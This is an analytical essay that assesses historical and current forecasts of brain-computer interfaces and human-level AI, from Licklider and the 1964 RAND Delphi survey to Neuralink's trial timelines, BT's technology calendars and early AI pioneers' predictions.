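Neuralink is still some way from selling a product. People who join the pivotal trial it announced in November 2026 should expect to take part for about 24 months, and the FDA may then need 12 to 18 months to review an application, according to a US government commission's estimate cited by unwire.hk (2026). If Neuralink waits for the full two years of results, it could not start selling before late 2029, more than eight years after Musk's date, though it could apply sooner with partial results. The implant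 also differs from the one Musk described, which was meant to repair the loss of "a certain cognitive element" after a stroke or tumour. Some stroke patients can join Neuralink's studies, but the device helps them control a computer and does not restore what the stroke destroyed.

The forecast for healthy users runs to 2027, so it is still pending. In MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It*, the reviewer answered in 2017 that "it's not going to happen", and he will very probably be right about the date. The new trial takes only people with severe paralysis from ALS. Neuralink has in effect moved its own date, too. In May 2026 its president confirmed plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Even that would be a first operation on a volunteer,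 well short of healthy people choosing implants over keyboards.

### CTRL-labs: wristbands now, implants in decades

By contrast, *Sooner than you think* (Kaifosh, 2019), a conference talk from CTRL-labs, described implants as "still decades away from exiting the lab" and said non-invasive neural interfaces were "finally here". As evidence for the second claim, it presented a kit that CTRL-labs was launching to let software developers experiment with its wristband. The company had a product to promote, and Facebook bought it that year for between $500 million and $1 billion.

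The claim about wristbands was right about the direction but too early. Meta (formerly Facebook) began selling its muscle-reading band to consumers six years after the talk. The company has been fairly open about how the technology differs from brain control. In *Inside Facebook Reality Labs*, it described the technology as "not akin to mind reading" and expected the first version to provide little more than a click.

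Implants left the lab much sooner than Kaifosh expected. T15, the man with ALS and a speech implant described in the previous section, was using his at home within about five years of the talk, and Neuracle won approval to sell its device in China within seven. But in the same sentence, Kaifosh also spoke of "changing how we interact with the digital world", which implants have not done for the general public. If he meant that both things were decades off, his forecast stays open until at least 2039.

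### Dates that are still open

Another of Musk's forecasts comes due on 31 December 2026. A year before that date, he announced that Neuralink would "start high-volume production" in 2026 and move to almost fully automated surgery, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* (2026). Neuralink had 21 participants at the end of January 2026, and *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports more than 30 by late November, an increase of roughly one a month. However, Musk's forecast was about production and gave no number, so it might be met if Neuralink makes many implants, even if few are used. The forecast is still pending, but the evidence so far suggests it will be missed.

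The Improve the News Foundation's *When Will Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs) Become Widely Available?* collects other predictions, including Musk's guess that there will be more than a million "augmented humans" by 2030. If they all had Neuralink implants, the number of users would have to grow more than 30,000-fold by the end of 2030, doubling about every three months. The number of users doubled about every 11 months between September 2025 and November 2026.

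The same collection includes an April 2025 remark by Thomas Oxley, the founder of Synchron: "Implantable BCI company? Not for the faint hearted. It's ~ 15+ years." The foundation lists this as an answer to the question of when interfaces will become widely available, which would mean 2040 or later. But the wording suggests that Oxley was warning other founders how long it takes to build such a company. If so, his 15 years start when a company is founded, and he gave no date for the technology as a whole. The history of the field supports his warning. NeuroPace, which makes an implant that detects and stops epileptic seizures, needed 20 years to develop its technology and get it through the regulators, according to Palmer, and an early attempt to commercialise the BrainGate implant failed.

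Other forecasts give dates from 2030 to 2045. In August 2025 Clinical Trials Arena, a trade publication, cited estimates of a market launch "as early as 2030". Neuracle's approval in March 2026 beat that date if any implanted interface counts, but no implant that lets users control a computer has reached the market yet. Beijing is aiming for large-scale production by 2030 and 3,000 operations a year with invasive interfaces. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur and futurist, expects interfaces to be cheap and widely adopted by 2035. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects them to expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, which is a forecast of cognitive extension rather than computer control.

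The forecast by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, is too vague to judge. He reportedly said that brain-computer interfaces would come "certainly within the next ten years", which the foundation takes to mean by 2026. Paralysed people had been using them since 2004, so he either predicted something that already existed or meant a bigger advance that has not happened.

### The trend in recorded neurons

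Hardly any of these dates came with a calculation. The main quantitative basis for one is a paper from 2011 by Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording of Northwestern University, who looked at how many neurons scientists had managed to record at the same time. Palmer reports that the number had doubled every seven years since the 1950s. If the doubling time is T, going from N₀ neurons to N₁ takes

t = T × log₂(N₁/N₀)

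In 2018 the implants used in people recorded about 200 neurons. Neuralink's team told Urban that an interface that "could really change the world" would record a million. That 5,000-fold increase is 12.3 doublings, which at seven years each would take about 86 years, until roughly 2104. Urban started from 500 neurons and used a doubling time of 7.4 years, which gives 81 years. Others told him that 100,000 neurons would be enough for many uses. Reaching that number from 200 would take 63 years at seven years per doubling.

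The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the count doubled every 18 months, as the number of transistors on a chip once did, Urban's 81 years would shrink to about 16. Musk's schedule could therefore be met only if progress outpaced the trend, as Urban says.

As of 2017, according to Urban, no human brain had held more than a couple of hundred electrodes at once. Neuralink's implant, which the first patient received in 2024, has 1,024 electrodes spread over 64 threads. Going from 200 to 1,024 electrodes in seven years is 2.4 doublings, or about one every three years. At that pace, reaching a million electrodes would take another 30 years, until the mid-2050s.

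This estimate is fragile because it rests on two data points and counts electrodes, not neurons. An electrode can pick up several neurons or none. Stevenson and Kording also used the record for any animal, not just humans. Animal experiments have long been ahead of human ones, so human implants can improve quickly by catching up, without any change in the overall trend.

Useful control of a computer does not depend simply on how many neurons are recorded. In 2018 Palmer reported that a paralysed person had typed eight words a minute with BrainGate, whose standard array has about 100 electrodes. T15 now averages 56 words a minute with 256 electrodes, so he is seven times as fast with about two and a half times as many. Much of the gain came from decoding attempted speech, with help from a language model. Many neurons in the movement areas also carry overlapping information, so a sample of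 a few hundred can be enough to tell which movement a person is attempting.

Better software can make up for lost hardware, as it did after electrode threads slipped out of place in Neuralink's first patient. In October 2026 the company claimed that an AI model trained on 50,000 hours of brain signals had made cursor control faster and calibration much quicker (Jin, 2026, *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*).

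The 86-year figure is a poor guide to medical use, which began with a few hundred neurons. It matters more for cognitive extension, the source of the million-neuron goal, but even there the number of neurons is only part of the problem. Urban points out that today's decoders match patterns of firing to simple commands, and that nobody knows how to exchange anything richer with a million neurons.

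### Did medical forecasts do better than consumer ones?

| Forecast | Threshold | Deadline | Outcome in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel researchers, 2009: implants replace keyboards | Consumer | 2020 | Missed |
| IBM, 2011: early uses in games | Consumer | End of 2016 | Met, but nearly true when made |
| Brown, 2011: thought-reading cap | Consumer | 2017 | Missed |
| Facebook, 2017: 100 words a minute, no implant | Consumer | "A few years" | Abandoned in 2021 |
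| Musk, 2017: product for brain injuries | Medical | About 2021 | Missed |
| Musk, 2017: healthy users | Consumer | 2025–2027 | Pending, very unlikely |
| Kaifosh, 2019: non-invasive interfaces are here | Consumer | 2019 | Developer kit only, reads muscles |
| Kaifosh, 2019: implants decades away | Medical and consumer | 2039 or later | Wrong for patients, open for the public |
| Musk, 2021: first human implant | Medical, trial only | 2022 | Missed by about a year |
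| Musk, 2022: first human implant | Medical, trial only | Mid-2023 | Missed by about eight months |
| Musk, 2025: high-volume production | Medical | End of 2026 | Pending, probably a miss |
| Clinical Trials Arena, 2025: market launch | Medical | 2030 | Met in China for a glove, pending for computers |
| Neuralink's president, 2026: implants in healthy people | Consumer | 2030 | Pending |
| Diamandis, 2026: widespread adoption | Consumer | 2035 | Pending |

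Medical forecasts missed by less than consumer ones. Musk was about a year late with his first patient, and his product for patients is more than five years overdue but has reached its pivotal trial. Intel's consumer implant is six years overdue and has not reached a first trial in healthy people. Patients also have more reason than healthy people to accept surgery for a slow interface. The comparison is weak, however, because Musk set every medical deadline in the table that has already passed, all for his own company.

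## What did forecasters who dated both expect to come first?

Most forecasters who dated both technologies expected intelligent machines first and a direct link between brain and computer years or decades later. Whether they were right depends on what the link has to do. Paralysed people have moved cursors with implants since 2004, long before a machine could answer questions on almost any subject. But several forecasters meant an implant that makes its user more intelligent, which does not exist.

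### Partnership before thinking machines

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that human brains and computers would, "in not too many years", be coupled very tightly. He asked for a desk surface on which a person and a computer could both write and draw, a large wall display for teams, and software that recognised speech. Most computers of the time offered nothing better than an electric typewriter. His equipment list contains no electrodes, so he was not forecasting brain implants, though his words can sound that way out of context.

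Licklider's reasons came partly from watching himself work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during working hours, and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by looking things up, doing calculations and plotting graphs. Once he had a graph, he could see the answer in seconds. If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, he would have finished almost seven times as fast. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample. He could do without a brain link because he wanted to hand over clerical work, and a screen, a pen and a microphone would be enough for that.

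Licklider took his date for thinking machines from a study group on the US Air Force's research needs, which had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking "of military significance" before 1980. He reckoned that left about five years to develop the human-computer partnership and 15 years to use it, though he added that the 15 might be "10 or 500". He was therefore confident that the partnership would come first, but not about how long it would be before machines could think alone. He conceded that in the distant future machines would probably outdo people at most thinking.

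Licklider was right about the order. People worked with computers through screens and keyboards for decades before machines could do much intellectual work by themselves, and the study group's estimate of 1980 was far too early for anything beyond narrow tasks. His forecast of a "thinking center" within 10 or 15 years was also fairly accurate. He pictured a computerised library, shared by many users and connected to other such centres by fast lines. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, began linking research computers in 1969. Licklider had some influence on this, because from 1962 he ran the Pentagon office that paid for much of the early work on shared computers.

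He was less accurate about speech recognition. He reported that several organisations would gladly commit to building a system that could recognise 2,000 clearly spoken words in five years. The main American research programme reached about half that vocabulary in 1976.

### How RAND questioned its experts

Four years after Licklider's paper, a group of experts estimated when a real link between brain and computer would arrive. Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe the survey in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They ran it at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that did much of its work for the US military, and used the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's earlier answers before each new round. It avoids open discussion because people in a meeting may follow the majority, or defend an opinion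 just because they have already stated it publicly.

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of those, 35 worked at RAND, seven were RAND consultants and 40 came from elsewhere, including six from Europe. They ran six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart and returned an average of 14.5 completed questionnaires per round.

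In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel for inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. In the second, members divided 100 percentage points among future periods for each invention, according to how likely it was to arrive in each period. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each member gave the invention a 50% chance of arriving. They then took the median and quartiles of those years, the quartiles being the dates that cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. In the third round, they told the panel where it broadly agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. In the fourth, they passed on some of those reasons and asked for new dates.

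A median is useful here because it can handle the answer "never". An average can't.

### The machine in 1990, the link in 2010

The automation panel gave a date for a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". It also gave one for a "man-machine symbiosis", in which a person extends his intelligence through a direct electromechanical connection between his brain and a computer. The science panel dated the symbiosis too.

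| Event | Panel | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with an IQ above 150 | Automation | 1984 | 1990 | 2000 |
| Brain link that extends intelligence | Automation | 1985 | 2010 | 2600 |
| Brain link that extends intelligence | Science | 1990 | 2020 | Never |

The automation panel expected the machine 20 years before the link. At least one later table shows a 30-year gap because it takes the first date, 1990, from one panel and the second, 2020, from the other.

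Gordon and Helmer also concluded from the answers that intelligent machines would come before the brain link. They included "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in their sketch of the year 2000, but left the link for a list of things conceivable by 2100. They also listed an actual symbiosis of man and machine among the ideas that had surprised them. Before the final round, they told the automation panel that most of its members expected the link "not in this century, if ever".

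The lower quartiles are only a year apart, so the panel's optimists expected the two inventions at almost the same time. The gap between the medians came from the rest of the panel. Across all the panels, the distance between the quartiles was on average about as long as the wait until the median date. For a median of 2010, that pattern would give quartiles of about 1995 and 2041, but the panel's quartiles for the link were 615 years apart, so the experts hardly agreed at all about it. They agreed unusually well about the IQ machine, with quartiles only 16 years apart when the same pattern would have given 26.

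The science panel's date of 2020 deserves even less weight, because the panel also gave 2020 as its median date for breeding intelligent apes and sea mammals to do menial work. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own short look back, attributes that idea to one expert, but Gordon and Helmer report the date as the panel's median. The panel seems to have used dates that far ahead for developments it couldn't rule out but didn't take quite seriously.

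### How the wording changed the dates

The automation panel was first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, which is close to what people now call superintelligence. At least a quarter of those who answered said "never". Gordon and Helmer then replaced this with the question about an IQ test, and the median answer was 1995, with an upper quartile of 2025. In the last round they added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the upper quartile to 2000.

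Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of how clearer wording can bring experts closer to agreement. The new wording was clearer, but it also described something much easier to achieve. A machine could pass an IQ test without being able to run a business, learn a new trade or remember what it did yesterday, so the panel's date of 1990 is not a forecast of AGI.

The question about the brain-computer link changed in the opposite direction. An earlier questionnaire for the automation panel described a symbiosis using "electrical brain pick-offs", which resembles a modern BCI. The final version required the connection to extend the user's intelligence, not just let them control a computer.

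### What became of the 1964 dates

No machine had met the IQ forecast by 1990, the median date, or by 2000, the upper quartile. AI systems that could read printed questions with diagrams became widely available in 2023, 33 years after the median. Whether such a system scores "above 150" depends on the test and on whether its training data included the questions. The score is also hard to interpret because fewer than one person in 2,000 reaches 150 on the usual scale, so test makers have few people to compare a machine with. A fair judge in December 2026 could say the forecast had been met, about 33 years late.

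This forecast missed badly even allowing for the panels' own uncertainty. Members of three panels, including the one on automation, gave the years by which they were 50% and 90% confident that an event would happen. On average, the wait for 90% was 1.8 times as long as the wait for 50%. That ratio would extend the 26-year wait for the IQ machine to 47 years. If the automation panel followed the usual pattern, it was about 90% confident of having the machine by 2011, 12 years before anything like it was generally available.

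No trial has shown that an implant extends its user's intelligence, so both median forecasts for the brain link have failed as worded. The quarter of the science panel that answered "never" has not yet been proved wrong. But if Gordon and Helmer had asked only whether electrical pick-offs could be used to control a computer, the automation panel's forecast of 2010 would have been about six years too late.

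Bauman does not judge whether either forecast came true. She counts language translators and artificial organs among the predictions that did, and notes that Pentagon researchers had put information directly into the brains of mice but that nobody had done so in humans. The science panel's median date for education by that method was 2600. The work on mice is some progress towards it, but does not bring a person's intelligence within reach of an implant.

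The automation panel was probably right about the order of the two events, since a machine that can take an IQ test exists but no implant yet extends intelligence. This is weak evidence of foresight, because a random guess between the two orders had an even chance of being right. The panels were also loosely defined. Members dropped out and were replaced, and people from one panel could answer another's questions. Since Gordon and Helmer published medians rather than each person's pair of dates, we can't tell how many respondents put the machine first.

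### BT's calendars moved the link closer

BT, the British telephone company, published several editions of a calendar of future technology. The edition of about 1999 predicted that machine knowledge would exceed human knowledge by 2020, that thought recognition would be an everyday means of input in 2025, and that there would be a full link to the brain in 2030. This is the same order that the RAND panel gave.

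BT moved its forecast for everyday thought recognition five to nine years earlier, although forecasts of this kind often slip as the date approaches. *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005) put it at 2016–2020 and the full brain link in the 2020s. Machine knowledge stayed roughly where it was, at 2016–2020. In six years, the expected wait for thought recognition had fallen from about 26 years to between 11 and 15.

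They gave no reason for bringing the dates forward. They may have been encouraged because paralysed people had begun to use implants the year before, but controlling a cursor in a trial is very different from everyday use by the public. Their list of future ways to operate machines doesn't suggest a careful estimate either, since it places thought recognition in the same five years as "holodecks", rooms lined with screens that surround the user with an artificial scene.

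The new dates also made the order less clear. Machine knowledge and thought recognition were now expected in the same period, and the full brain link came before "robots physically and mentally superior to humans", which was listed under the 2030s. But a separate list of wild cards gave 2015 as the earliest date for computers and robots to become superior to humans. A reader could therefore cite the 2005 edition as evidence that BT expected AGI either before or after the brain link.

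Neild and Pearson said in their introduction that they were not claiming the events would happen, only that "they are possible". They offered the calendar as material for workshops and invited readers to ask whether each entry was likely. The caveat is fair, but it makes the calendar almost impossible to score, because an event described only as possible in 2020 may have a 5% chance or a 95% chance, and its absence in 2021 would not prove the entry wrong. The five-year windows also suggest a precision that Neild and Pearson disclaimed.

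If the entries are read as forecasts anyway, thought recognition missed both its dates, 2025 in the first calendar and 2016–2020 in the second. The full brain link is due by the end of 2029 in the later edition and very probably won't arrive by then. Machine knowledge is too vague to judge because neither date comes with a way to measure it. The 2005 edition did better with a more concrete series, in which an "AI entity" passes GCSEs (exams English pupils take at 16) in 2008–2012, A levels (at 18) in 2011–2015 and a degree in 2013–2017. AI systems did learn to pass exams at these levels, but most of that progress came after 2020, and it came quickly rather than at the pace of a human education.

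### Two opposite orders

Justin Rattner, then Intel's chief technology officer, expected mind-reading computers to come first, in 2020, and the gap between human and machine intelligence to close in 2050. The 2020 date also became attached to Intel's Pittsburgh laboratory, and it was wrong in both cases. The 2050 forecast is still open. If AGI arrives before computers can read minds in any everyday sense, Rattner will also have had the order wrong.

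The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects the reverse order, with human-level AI by 2029 and, in the 2030s, tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels that connect the brain to remote computers. He thinks this will multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. All three dates are still in the future.

| Forecast | Machine intelligence | Brain link | Expected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND automation panel, 1964 | 1990, IQ above 150 | 2010, extends intelligence | Machine |
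| BT, about 1999 | 2020, exceeds human knowledge | 2030, full link | Machine |
| Neild and Pearson, 2005 | 2016–2020 for knowledge, 2030s for superior robots | 2020s, full link | Depends on the entry |
| Rattner | 2050, gap with humans closes | 2020, mind-reading computers | Link |
| Kurzweil | 2029, human level | 2030s, brain connected to computers | Machine |

The table is too small and its entries too varied to show which order forecasters generally expected. No two rows define machine intelligence the same way, and the brain links differ in purpose. Rattner's mind-reading computer would let a user give commands, while Kurzweil's link would add to the brain's own capacity. The two therefore disagree less about the order than they seem to, since someone could consistently expect simple brain control first, AGI second and cognitive extension last.

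### Why the two technologies moved at different speeds

Developers can copy software at almost no cost, test a new version on thousands of problems overnight and discard it if it fails. Testing a brain implant requires surgery and months or years of follow-up for each person, and a serious mistake may injure them. Neuralink's pivotal trial and the FDA's review should together take at least three years, and those are only the last two stages for one finished design.

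Such delays compound. If each new version of a product is 20% better than the one before, a developer who completes a version every six months gets through 20 in a decade, and the last is about 38 times as good as the original (1.2²⁰). A developer who needs three years for each version completes only three, and the last is about 1.7 times as good as the original (1.2³). The 20% is invented, and real progress is less regular, but the example shows how a difference in cycle length can produce a much larger difference in the result.

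AI developers also have far more data than BCI researchers. They train large language models on trillions of words, most of which people had already written for other purposes. BCI researchers have no comparable stock of existing recordings, so they have to collect nearly all their data themselves, from about 100 people with long-term implants. Neuralink claims to have used 50,000 hours of brain signals for training. Even if those hours had all been speech at 56 words a minute, T15's everyday pace with his speech implant, they would come to only 168 million words.

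The contrast between AI and BCIs is only partial, because a BCI includes software, which has improved quickly. A software update restored cursor control to Neuralink's first participant. The slow parts are the electrodes, the surgery and the proof that both remain safe for years. Synchron paused its trials over a poorly performing lead, which a software update cannot replace.

Healthy people also needed a brain link less than the forecasters assumed. Licklider's partnership between people and computers developed through screens, keyboards and, eventually, speech. As these improved, surgery became harder to justify. AI had no equally good substitute, since the main alternative was to pay a person, so it attracted far more customers and investment than implants ever have.

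None of this explains the first 50 years. Software was as easy to copy in 1970 as it is now, yet the RAND panel's IQ machine was more than three decades late. Easy copying and testing helped only once researchers had methods that improved steadily with more data and computing power. Before that, AI could stall for years while medical devices improved slowly. A forecaster in 1990 who considered only how fast software could be copied would have been much too optimistic about AI.

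### Would AGI bring the interface sooner?

Kurzweil's dates are linked, because he expects AI at human level and beyond to speed up the engineering of devices small enough to enter the brain. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, similarly assumes that superhuman AI researchers would compress years of technical progress into months. If this is right, AGI would shorten the wait for a brain link, and today's slow trend in implants would be a poor guide to when one will arrive.

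Some evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. AI has already improved brain-computer interfaces, as T15's speech decoder shows. More capable AI could presumably design electrodes, choose materials and find patterns in brain signals that researchers have missed. Finding those patterns matters most for cognitive extension, which needs far more than the simple commands that interfaces decode today.

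Yet AI can shorten only some of the steps. If a share s of a project's schedule can't be shortened, then even infinitely fast work on everything else speeds up the whole by no more than

1/s

Neuralink's timeline gives a rough estimate of s. There are 12 to 13 years between Musk's announcement in 2017 and a possible launch in late 2029, and the pivotal trial and the FDA's review take at least three of them. So s is about a quarter, and an AI that did all the other work instantly would have made the project about four times as fast. This overstates the speedup, because the other nine or so years included animal tests and early human trials, which also take time that an AI could not shorten just by thinking faster.

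If AGI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, the same three years would put the first approved implant for patients in 2032 at the earliest. The AGI would have to produce a finished design immediately, and regulators would have to skip the early trials. Healthy users would come later, since regulators accept less risk for them. A first device in the 2030s is therefore not impossible, but the decade would leave little time for large numbers of ordinary people to connect their brains to computers.

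A government that feared falling behind might change the rules to allow shorter trials or let volunteers accept more danger. In Gordon and Helmer's 1964 survey, the weapons panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half for more than half the systems. That was only expert opinion, and it concerned weapons, which need no long-term follow-up in patients. A crash programme for brain implants could not shorten the five years needed to see how brain tissue reacts to an electrode over that time.

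AGI could also make people less interested in a brain link. If a machine can do a task after hearing one spoken sentence, a healthy person gains little from surgery that lets them send the request faster. Musk drew the opposite conclusion from the same prospect, and wanted interfaces for healthy people so that they could keep up with AI. We don't know which conclusion the public would agree with, since most people have never had to choose. Licklider expected the partnership between people and machines to be an interim before machines did most of the thinking alone, which gives people no obvious reason to have surgery when that interim ends.

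Kurzweil's interface date depends on his AGI date, so the two are not separate tests of his judgement. If AGI comes ten years late, his brain link will probably be late as well, and scoring this as two misses would count the same mistake twice. If AGI comes on time but the link does not, he will have been wrong to assume that a lack of intelligence was what held the interface back.

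## How did forecasts of AGI and superintelligence made before 2016 fare?

All the famous forecasts of human-level AI from the 1950s and 1960s have failed. Forecasters since the late 1980s mostly chose dates between 2023 and 2050, so nearly all of their forecasts are still pending. The early record is bad, but popular quotations make it look a little worse, because people often leave out a qualification when repeating them and a magazine may have invented one of the worst examples.

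### Simon and Newell's ten years

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) made four predictions for the following ten years. Herbert Simon, an American AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had delivered the text as a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, so the deadline was November 1967. The predictions, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), were that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it; that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about such programs.

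The chess prediction came true 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem prediction was almost as late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, although people had posed the problem. Psychologists borrowed many ideas from computing, but by 1967 most of their theories were not programs. The music prediction is hard to judge because Simon and Newell did not say which critics had to approve or how many. It was also partly true already, since a computer at the University of Illinois was composing in 1957 and Simon had heard from "a competent judge" that the results were interesting.

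Simon judged his predictions much more favorably. According to *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), he said in a 1994 interview that everything had come true except the chess prediction, which was off "by only a factor of 4". He had predicted in 1957 that it would take ten years, and four times that gives 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. If Langlois has the date of the interview right, Simon's revised estimate was an excellent forecast. In an email exchange with Rapaport (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the same predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

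The evidence behind the speech was thin, and Simon acknowledged that successful programs of the relevant kind were "still very few". One could prove theorems in logic, another had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and others designed small electric motors or played decent checkers. Simon and Newell thought these programs showed how people solve problems that have no reliable step-by-step method, and they expected the rest to follow quickly. Muehlhauser reports that many of their colleagues also believed a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Deep Blue showed otherwise, because it could do almost nothing except play chess.

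The speech also contains a sentence that people quote as a forecast of AGI. Simon and Newell predicted that "in a visible future" machines would be able to handle every kind of problem that people have worked on. Nobody can score this forecast because it has no date.

### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable within 20 years of "doing any work that a man can do". Many people date the remark to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. His deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 at the latest, counting from the reprint.

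Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including rough manual work and services that depend on face-to-face contact. But people can have a comparative advantage even in jobs that computers do better. Langlois quotes Simon's own illustration. If computers are a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling staff complaints, a firm will give the complaints to the executives.

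Langlois also quotes stronger claims from the same essay. Simon expected that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organisation. He said it would be surprising if computers did not match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. The famous line is therefore a fair summary of what he thought machines would be able to do, and the forecast failed. Muehlhauser's reading has some support, because Simon thought that replacing human eyes, hands and legs was much further off, which is hard to reconcile with "any work".

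Simon did better on the economy. He expected automation to move people out of routine production and into maintenance, design, management and personal services. Forty-two years later, Langlois thought this part of the essay had held up remarkably well.

### Good's moving date

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, made four forecasts in 11 years, and Muehlhauser traced all four to their original wording. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which puts it between 1972 and 1989. His guess was conditional on someone building one within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year and put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

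Good made his best-known forecast in 1965, when he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" was "more probable than not" within the 20th century. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities, which is close to what people now call superintelligence. Such a machine could design better machines, so he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

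All four dates passed without such a machine. The 1965 forecast's Brier score depends on what probability Good meant by "more probable than not". It is 0.26 if he meant 51%, about the same as for a 50% forecast, and a worse 0.81 if he meant 90%.

Good explained his reasoning in 1962. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, engineers could then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and a little more money would make it a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a better machine. The weak point was that Good assumed every step after the lizard-level machine would need only more money. Nobody had built that machine, and he had no evidence that the later steps would need no new ideas.

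### What Minsky said, and what he may not have said

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. Because he said "may", the forecast cannot be proved wrong, but he died in January 2016 without seeing it happen. In 1967 he was more confident. He was convinced that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the forecast failed. The claim about compartments of intellect is much closer to being true in 2026, about 30 years after that deadline.

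Minsky denied making the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years", or by 1978. According to histories of the field that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky rejected the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser did not find.

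There are good reasons to believe Minsky. Darrach was writing about a robot called Shakey, whose name he misspelled throughout. He claimed it could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. He also called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were changing computers. The quotation therefore shouldn't be counted among Minsky's forecasts.

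Minsky later said that he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying this before 1981, or of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977. A forecast with so wide a range could not be proved wrong for four centuries. McCarthy may have been more hopeful when he was younger. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

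### Dates from computing power

Later forecasters often started from the brain's computing power. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do the work of the retina and scaled the figure up to the whole brain. He arrived at about ten trillion operations a second, which he expected in supercomputers by 2010 and in personal computers by 2030. He thought robots with human intelligence would be common within 50 years, or by 2038.

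In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993) took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and predicted that people would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The 30 years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, although Vinge could have argued that the means existed and nobody had yet used them properly. His later date, 2030, has not yet passed.

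In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of this century (by the end of 2033). He estimated the brain's computing power at 100 trillion to 100,000 trillion operations a second, and expected computers to reach the higher figure between 2015 and 2024.

Bostrom and Moravec were right about the hardware. By 2010 the fastest supercomputers were more than 100 times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain, and in 2018 one passed Bostrom's upper figure, but human-level intelligence did not arrive at either point. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) criticised arguments of this type in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguishing "grind", progress that comes from more work and money, from "insight", which needs new ideas. Experts can forecast grind fairly well. A date for AGI based on computing power is therefore only as reliable as the argument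 that no new insight is needed, and forecasters often left out that argument.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a more useful forecast in 2011 by attaching probabilities to dates. Alexander Kruel, who was interviewing researchers about the risks of AI, asked him when human-level machine intelligence would arrive if no catastrophe intervened. Legg gave it a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. It did not arrive by 2018, which was the likely outcome under his forecast.

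| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer is chess champion | 1967 | Missed by 30 years |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any human work | 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Intelligence explosion | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | 1992–1997 | Missed |
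| Attributed to Minsky, 1970 | Average human intelligence | 1978 | Missed, but probably not his |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level robots common | 2038 | Pending |
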